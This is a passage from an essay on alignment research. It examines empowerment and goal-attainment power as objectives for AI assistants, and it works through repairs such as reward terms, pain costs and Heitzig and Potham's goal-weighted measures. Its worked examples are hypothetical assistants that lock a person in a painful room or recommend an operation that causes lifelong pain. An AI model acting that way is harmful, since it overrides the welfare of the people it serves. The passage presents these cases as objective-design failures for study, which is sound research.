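Sen warns against confusing three matters: how much freedom someone has, how much it matters to her wellbeing, and what part it should play in judging what is good for society or right to do. The dispute between counting and weighting is mostly about the first. Even if counting were the right way to measure freedom, we would still not know how good it is for a person to have more of it, or what she should give up to get it.

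A measure of freedom could be right to ignore pain, but an assistant that maximised only that measure would be wrong to ignore it. In the same way, a thermometer should show the correct temperature whether or not the room is comfortable, but nobody would want a heating system that made the room as hot as possible.

Carter's own theory gives freedom a limited role of this kind. He describes it as one of the things a just society should distribute fairly, which leaves room for others. *Measuring freedom, and its value*, a thesis on the subject, notes that if freedom is valuable in itself, more of it is always better, other things being equal. The researchers who introduced empowerment attached the same condition to their advice to keep one's options open, and it isn't met when the extra options come with constant pain.

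Many liberals want to consider both the number of freedoms and their worth. Garnett explains that they accept some reasons for neutrality but don't treat them as decisive in every case. He quotes Matthew Kramer, who argues that although people sometimes misjudge the importance of particular freedoms, they are very often right. On this view, an assistant should be wary of ranking religions or careers, where reasonable people disagree and mistakes are easy to make, but it has much less reason to be neutral about a severe pain that the person wants to stop.

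Pattanaik and Xu also looked for ways to combine quantity and quality. Foster describes three rankings they studied with Bossert in 1993. One compares menus by their best option and uses the number of options only to break ties. Another does the reverse. The third ranks one menu above another only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one.

In either mood, the woman planning her afternoon would prefer something on the leisure menu to any of the chores. The leisure menu therefore ranks higher if the best option is compared first, but the chores rank higher if the number of options is. The third ranking doesn't order the two menus, because the leisure menu has better options and the chore menu has more of them. To choose between the two plans for her, an assistant would still need to know how much an extra option is worth compared with a better afternoon.

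## Can the measure be changed so that the quality of states counts?

Empowerment has no way to weigh extra options against better states, but a designer can add one, either by including a second score or by changing what the channel counts. A designer can also replace channel capacity with a measure of how likely people are to get what they pursue.

### Adding a reward

The simplest repair adds a term for how good the state is:

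score(s) = W(s) + c × E(s)

W(s) is an estimate of the person's welfare in state s, E(s) is her empowerment there, and c sets how much each bit of empowerment counts. Swapping pleasant and painful outcomes changes W, and therefore the score.

In the painful room, the assistant would leave the door open only if each step in comfort earned a bonus of at least about 2.9 bits. If W is −1 for a step in pain and +1 for a step in comfort, c has to be below about 0.69 for the assistant to leave the door open.

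A low c may not be enough, because W never rises above 1 while empowerment has no upper limit. With c at 0.1, the assistant would lock the door again if the room offered more than 21 bits of empowerment, which a board of 22 two-way switches could provide. A designer could prevent this by capping the empowerment term at 5 bits, so that it adds at most half a point per step. That is too little to outweigh the difference between pain and comfort, but enough to decide between two equally comfortable places.

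*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* suggests a more modest role for empowerment, which is to help a robot choose between several ways of doing the same job. But if empowerment only broke exact ties, it would seldom matter, because exact ties are rare. Salge and Polani noticed this problem when they considered ranking their three measures. If human empowerment always came first, the other two would hardly ever matter, because human empowerment nearly always differs slightly between options. Likewise, an assistant that always put comfort first could confine someone to make them slightly more comfortable.

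A designer also has to choose the weight c. Du and colleagues could tune it for their lunar-lander copilot by counting successful landings. Tuning it for people's lives would require a similar record of how well those lives go, but empowerment was supposed to work without that knowledge. Du and colleagues' method doesn't provide it, because the original reward in their formula is meant for general matters such as avoiding collisions.

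Salge and Polani hoped that with a long enough horizon, nobody would need to set such weights by hand. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let someone destroy every peaceful robot on earth. Over a long period, the loss of the robots would leave many people unprotected, so human empowerment alone might favour the scratch. This works when each side of the trade-off eventually affects what people can do. A pain that never limits anyone's abilities has no such effect, so the designer would still have to set its weight.

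### Values now, options later

Jacob Cannell's proposal was to learn people's short-term values and leave the long term to empowerment. He gave no formula for the combination, but a natural one is

score = Σ γᵗ V(sₜ) + c × γᴴ E(s_H)

The sum runs over the first H steps, V is the learned value of each state, and E is the person's empowerment at step H. The good meal now counts through V, and so does any pain in the first H steps.

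Pain that begins after H has passed does not count. Suppose that H is seven days and a patient has to choose between two operations. The first leaves her sore for a week and then well. The second spares her the sore week but leaves her with a dull ache that begins after that week and lasts for life. She can do the same things after either operation, so the empowerment terms are equal. Under the learned values, seven sore days count against the first operation and nothing counts against the second, so the assistant recommends the second. A week later it would start to count the ache, but by then no one could undo the operation. A longer H would prevent the mistake, but only by making the recommendation depend more on the learned values.

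Du and colleagues suggest that an assistant should normally help with the goal it has inferred, and use empowerment when the person is stuck. They point out that when their goal-inferring assistant had blocked the square the person wanted, switching to empowerment would have made it move the block away. This suits empowerment, which is good at detecting a lack of options, and it limits the harm from ignoring quality, because the assistant would maximise options only for people who had almost none. The assistant would still need a reliable way to tell that someone is stuck, since a person who stands still may already be where she wants to be.

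### Choosing which outcomes to tell apart

A designer can also leave the formula alone and change the readings that go into it. Let f be a rule that merges some readings and keeps others apart. The score is then

E_f(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; f(S))

Merging readings can lower the score but never raise it. For example, if all the forms in the records office are treated as one outcome, the office scores lower than the concert.

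*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* calls the choice of sensors a less obvious parameter of a method with few others. Evolution roughly justifies the choice for animals, because species tend to lose senses they don't need. A robot usually has more sensors than it needs, and Salge and Polani suggest using mainly those connected with "capabilities worth preserving". They also score groups of sensors separately, so that a designer can weight one group more than another. They expect a bit of control over a person's own situation to be worth more than a bit of control over the robot.

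Suppose a designer merges all painful outcomes into a single reading, "pain". The woman's room then has two outcomes when the door is open, pain and leaving, so it scores 1 bit, and it scores zero when the door is locked. The comfortable place outside has two outcomes and also scores 1 bit. The assistant now leaves the door open. The designer only had to identify which outcomes are painful, without assigning a number to any of them.

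The assistant has no reason to help a person leave a room with an open exit for a comfortable place, because both have the same score. A person with no choices scores zero whether she is in agony or in bliss. Adding the possibility of agony to two comfortable outcomes still raises the score from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, although under the changed measure a thousand kinds of agony would add no more than one kind does.

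The merger also makes the measure ignore partial relief. Suppose a patient has a pump that lets her lower her pain from 9 to 3. Both levels count as "pain", so her control over the pump adds nothing to her score, and the assistant could take the pump away without lowering that score. If the designer separates the two levels again to protect the pump, the assistant again has a reason to provide more kinds of pain.

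### Limiting the pain, or putting a price on it

Information theory has a standard way to combine capacity with cost. Engineers may want to know how much information a transmitter can send if its average power must stay below some limit. The answer is the capacity-cost function. The information theorist Richard Blahut covered this case in the 1972 paper that empowerment researchers cite for their method of computing capacity. With pain as the cost, it becomes

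E(s; κ) = max over p(a) of I(A; S), subject to average pain ≤ κ

Here κ is the highest average pain that the designer allows. Suppose that the fifteen outcomes inside the painful room all hurt at level 8 out of 10, and leaving doesn't hurt. With the door open, the score depends on the limit as follows:

| Average pain allowed | Largest share of painful outcomes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits |
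| 1 | 12.5% | 1.03 bits |
| 2 | 25% | 1.79 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 2.95 bits |
| 7.5 or more | 93.75% | 4 bits |

With the door locked, the average is 8 for every mixture of actions, so no mixture meets a limit below 8. If the designer counts breaking the limit as worse than any score, the assistant leaves the door open.

However, pain within the limit doesn't lower the score. At a limit of 2, nine places with a constant pain of 2 still score higher than eight places with none. The limit also doesn't help someone whose pain is above it everywhere, because the assistant can't rank situations that all exceed the limit.

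The limit applies to the mixture of actions that gives the highest score, which may be very different from what the person does. Suppose the pain in a room stops only when someone types a twenty-digit code. The calculation treats the code as something the woman inside can type, as with Cannell's cryptocurrency keystrokes, so the room can meet the limit even though she doesn't know the code.

A price on pain avoids the first two problems. The score becomes

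max over p(a) of [I(A; S) − λ × average pain]

where λ is the number of bits that one point of pain costs. In a world without chance, this equals

log₂ Σ 2^(−λ d(s))

where the sum runs over the outcomes within reach and d(s) is the pain in each. If λ is zero, the formula counts outcomes as before. If λ is 0.5, an outcome with pain at level 8 counts as only a sixteenth of an outcome. The painful room then scores about 0.95 bit with the door open and −0.09 with it locked, and the comfortable place scores 1. For ten steps in which she leaves as soon as she can, the assistant leaves the door open if λ is above about 0.36.

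Subtracting half a bit per unit of pain also makes a constant pain count. Eight places, each with a pain of 7, score 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 bits, while the same places without pain score 3, so a cure is worth 3.5 bits. Adding a bad option never lowers the score, because it adds a small positive amount to the sum. This avoids an odd result of some value-weighted measures of freedom, in which a person becomes less free by gaining an option she can ignore.

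Empowerment researchers already use relatives of this idea with other costs. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* mentions a fast method for robots with continuous movements, which treats the world as a channel with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Such a channel would have infinite capacity without a limit on the strength of its input, so the calculation has to limit the power of the robot's actions. Heitzig and Potham compare their own measure with

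max over p(a) of [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A)]

which has the same form as capacity with a price on pain. But the cost here is the unpredictability of an action's result, and ζ sets its price. Replacing unpredictability with pain would take little new mathematics.

Choosing what to penalize is the hard part. If the designer penalizes only pain, the man in the records office stays as bored as before. To include boredom, loneliness and grief, the designer needs a number for every outcome, which is as much as a reward function requires. The penalty also doesn't solve the problem of the twenty-digit code.

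### Counting the goals a person can reach

To exclude control that people can't use, a measure has to include how they behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) starts from a list of possible goals, each a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each goal, a robot predicts how the person would pursue it and works out how likely she would be to succeed.

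Their 2026 paper gives the chance of reaching goal g from state s as a recursion:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended and the goal does not hold.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

With γ at 0.99, a goal that she is certain to reach counts as 0.99 from one step away, about 0.98 from two and about 0.97 from three. If the last step fails half the time and she gets no second try, the value three steps away falls to about 0.49. Her power then combines the goals:

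Power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals on the list. If she can reach with certainty any of k goals, her power is log₂ k, the same as her empowerment in a world with k distinguishable outcomes.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that a few reliable goals count for more than many doubtful ones. Suppose a person can choose either of two certain outcomes, or choose which of two coins to toss, where each coin has two possible outcomes and all four are different. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases. With ζ = 2, power is 1 bit for the certain outcomes and zero for the coins, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry, since a person has log₂ k bits with full control over k outcomes and −log₂ k bits if she gets one of them at random whatever she does.

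This measure handles several of the earlier problems. The twenty-digit code adds almost nothing to the woman's power, since she would be very unlikely to type it even if she wanted the pain to stop. Shuffled keys lower her power because she no longer gets the letter she wants. The robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, but it doesn't need to know which goal this person has.

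Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version on a grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a goal the robot didn't know. Every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learnt to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Again, no square was unpleasant, so the test doesn't show how the robot would treat bad goals.

### What does reaching goals guarantee?

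Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how this kind of power relates to empowerment. Between the two they place goal revelation, the information that the course of events gives about which goal the person was pursuing. Their theorem is a chain:

floor from power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from her actual actions ≤ empowerment

All four are in bits, and empowerment here is the version that covers the whole path and lets the person react along the way.

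The chain is easiest to follow from the left. Imagine an observer who sees a goal come true and guesses that the person was pursuing it. If people usually reach their goals, the guess is usually right, so events must reveal a good deal about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing, turns the success rate into a minimum number of bits. For N equally likely goals, and with c = 2^Power / N, the minimum is

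c × Power + (1 − c) × log₂ [(N − 2^Power) / (N − 1)]

when power is zero or more. This floor rises with power and reaches log₂ N, the most that anyone could learn about the goal, when she can reach every goal for certain. The proof assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals at once.

The next step holds because a person's goal affects the world only through her actions, so events can't reveal more about her goal than her actions convey. The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over possible ways of acting, and her actual behaviour is one of them.

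The earlier interface delivers the pursued goal 90% of the time, with one action for each of its two goals. With ζ and γ at 1, the floor is about 0.53 bit, and the other three quantities are each 0.9. Swapping the wires leaves those three unchanged but lowers the floor to zero. A high success rate therefore guarantees some empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment without any success.

The board of switches from the discussion of horizons is the extreme case. Its empowerment is 9 bits, compared with 3.70 for the arrangement with four reachable goals, yet it makes all four goals unattainable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board has higher empowerment at any horizon once it has more switches than there are goals, and that the difference grows without limit as switches and steps increase. Goal-attainment power reverses the ranking, since the four goals give 2 bits and the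 board gives a sum of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

They also compared the measures in worlds that they had not designed to make them disagree. A computer generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state a person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was a possible goal. The averages were:

| Quantity | Average |
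|---|---|
| Floor from power | 0.274 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits |

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which makes the agreement sound weaker than it is. Two random picks from 50 states would match 2% of the time, and the best state for goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. But the environments contained no useless switches or swapped wires, and agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. No outcome was better for the person than any other, so the simulation doesn't test whether any of the measures leads to good states.

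A further theorem allows goals to overlap and uses figures that a company could collect from records of real use. It compares how often people achieve the goal they pursue with how often a goal would be met by chance. With four goals, a success rate of 90% and no goals met by chance, it guarantees about 1.5 of the possible 2 bits of goal revelation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using this to monitor a system but warn against training on it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. The records would have to include each user's goal, and they still wouldn't show whether achieving it benefited the user.

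The paper makes no claim that empowerment, goal revelation or goal-attainment power would be a safe objective on its own.

### Is goal-attainment power indifferent too?

A measure built on goals need not favour what people want. One of the axioms in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, neutrality, requires that power depend only on how many goals a person can attain with each degree of success, not on which goals they are. Swapping a person's chance of ending up in comfort with their chance of ending up in agony therefore leaves their power unchanged.

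Another axiom favours concentrating success in goals that are already easy to reach. Suppose a woman would succeed 50% of the time if she sought comfort and 80% of the time if she sought burning skin. With ζ = 2, these chances contribute 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 to the sum. If the robot changed them to 40% and 90%, they would contribute 0.16 + 0.81 = 0.97, so her power would rise even though comfort became harder to reach.

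The result for the painful room is much the same as before. Suppose the list has 17 possible goals: 15 painful conditions inside the room and two comfortable ones outside, and ignore delays. She can reach all 17 with the door open, 15 with it locked, and only two once she has left. In a simplified, one-person version of the 2025 objective, the robot's reward at each step is −1/X, where X is the number of goals she can reach. The robot doesn't know that she wants to leave. It predicts her behaviour by drawing one of the 17 goals at each step, all equally likely. Over ten steps, the expected total is higher with the door locked (about −0.67) than with it open (about −2.3).

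Heitzig and Potham's robot maximises "softly", which means it usually, but not always, takes the action with the higher score. At the setting used in their grid experiment, it would still be about 500 times as likely to lock the door as to leave it open.

Under this measure, people's own choices protect them. If the robot leaves all 17 goals open, the woman can reach comfort, because the measure counts only goals she knows how to attain, and she will go there if she chooses well. This is an advantage over channel capacity. The protection fails when the robot has a reason to close the goal she would choose, and the formula treats the loss of comfort like the loss of any other goal.

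Pain that she can't affect also makes no difference to the measure. Suppose the possible goals are to reach any one of eight places, either in pain or without it. While she is ill she can reach all eight only in pain, and after a cure she can reach all eight only without it, so her power is 3 bits in both cases.

Neutrality has a further effect when a robot serves several people. Heitzig and Potham combine their individual powers as

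P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × Power)

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two things can't be made up for by any gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit. This is a strong safeguard for people who can do very little, including the kind of bystander whom an assistant might otherwise shut in. But it ranks need by power alone. Suppose a woman in constant pain has 10 bits and a contented man has 2. An extra bit for him reduces the sum 256 times as much as an extra bit for her, so the robot would help him first.

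### What Heitzig and Potham say about wellbeing

Both papers name wellbeing as one of the things they hope to promote, and the 2025 paper calls the ability to pursue diverse goals "essential for wellbeing". That claim is weaker than saying that power is wellbeing, and it may well be true. But the formulas have no term for wellbeing, and both papers say the approach still needs tests with real people. The 2026 paper adopts the working hypothesis that a robot can be safe and useful while ignoring people's actual goals.

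Heitzig and Potham count harm by its effect on a person's later power. If a robot could give someone the means to hurt herself, it would weigh the power she gains by having them against the power she might lose by using them. They expect the robot to hand them over only if it estimates that she will most probably not hurt herself. An injury that causes pain but leaves her abilities intact would not count. They do say that their measures will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, which is one reason they have the robot maximise softly.

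Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also recognise that the list of goals can distort the result. A list may divide some kinds of goal much more finely than others, counting thirty kinds of pain as thirty goals and comfort as one. They suggest making every possible state a goal instead, but the result would then depend on how finely the robot's model of the world divides pain and comfort, which is the sensor problem again. A robot might also influence the choice of list, a danger they leave to a companion paper.

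Another idea in the 2026 paper is to use power as a limit, so that the robot would help a person with whatever she seems to want unless this reduced people's long-term power. Heitzig and Potham warn that this rule might be impossible to satisfy, and the painful room is an example. Locking the door takes away two of her goals, and leaving it open lets her go to a place where she has only two left. Both options reduce her power, so the rule forbids both.

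Their most promising suggestion gives up neutrality. The robot would start out ignorant of what people want, learn from what they do, and weight each goal by the probability p(g) that the person has it:

Power(s) = log₂ [N × Σ p(g) × C(s, g)^ζ]

N is the number of goals, and equal probabilities give back the original formula. In the painful room, the robot would leave the door open if it estimated more than about a 47% chance that she wants one of the comfortable conditions. After watching a few people in pain, its estimate would probably be far higher. A cure would count too, because it lets people reach goals they are likely to have.

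Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle ground between an assistant that only empowers people and one that infers what they want, with the balance set by how fast it learns. The robot would again have to learn what people want, though it could start from general patterns instead of identifying one person's exact goal. It would also inherit people's mistakes, because the weights reflect how likely someone is to pursue a goal. Smoking a cigarette would still count heavily for a smoker who wishes he didn't want one.
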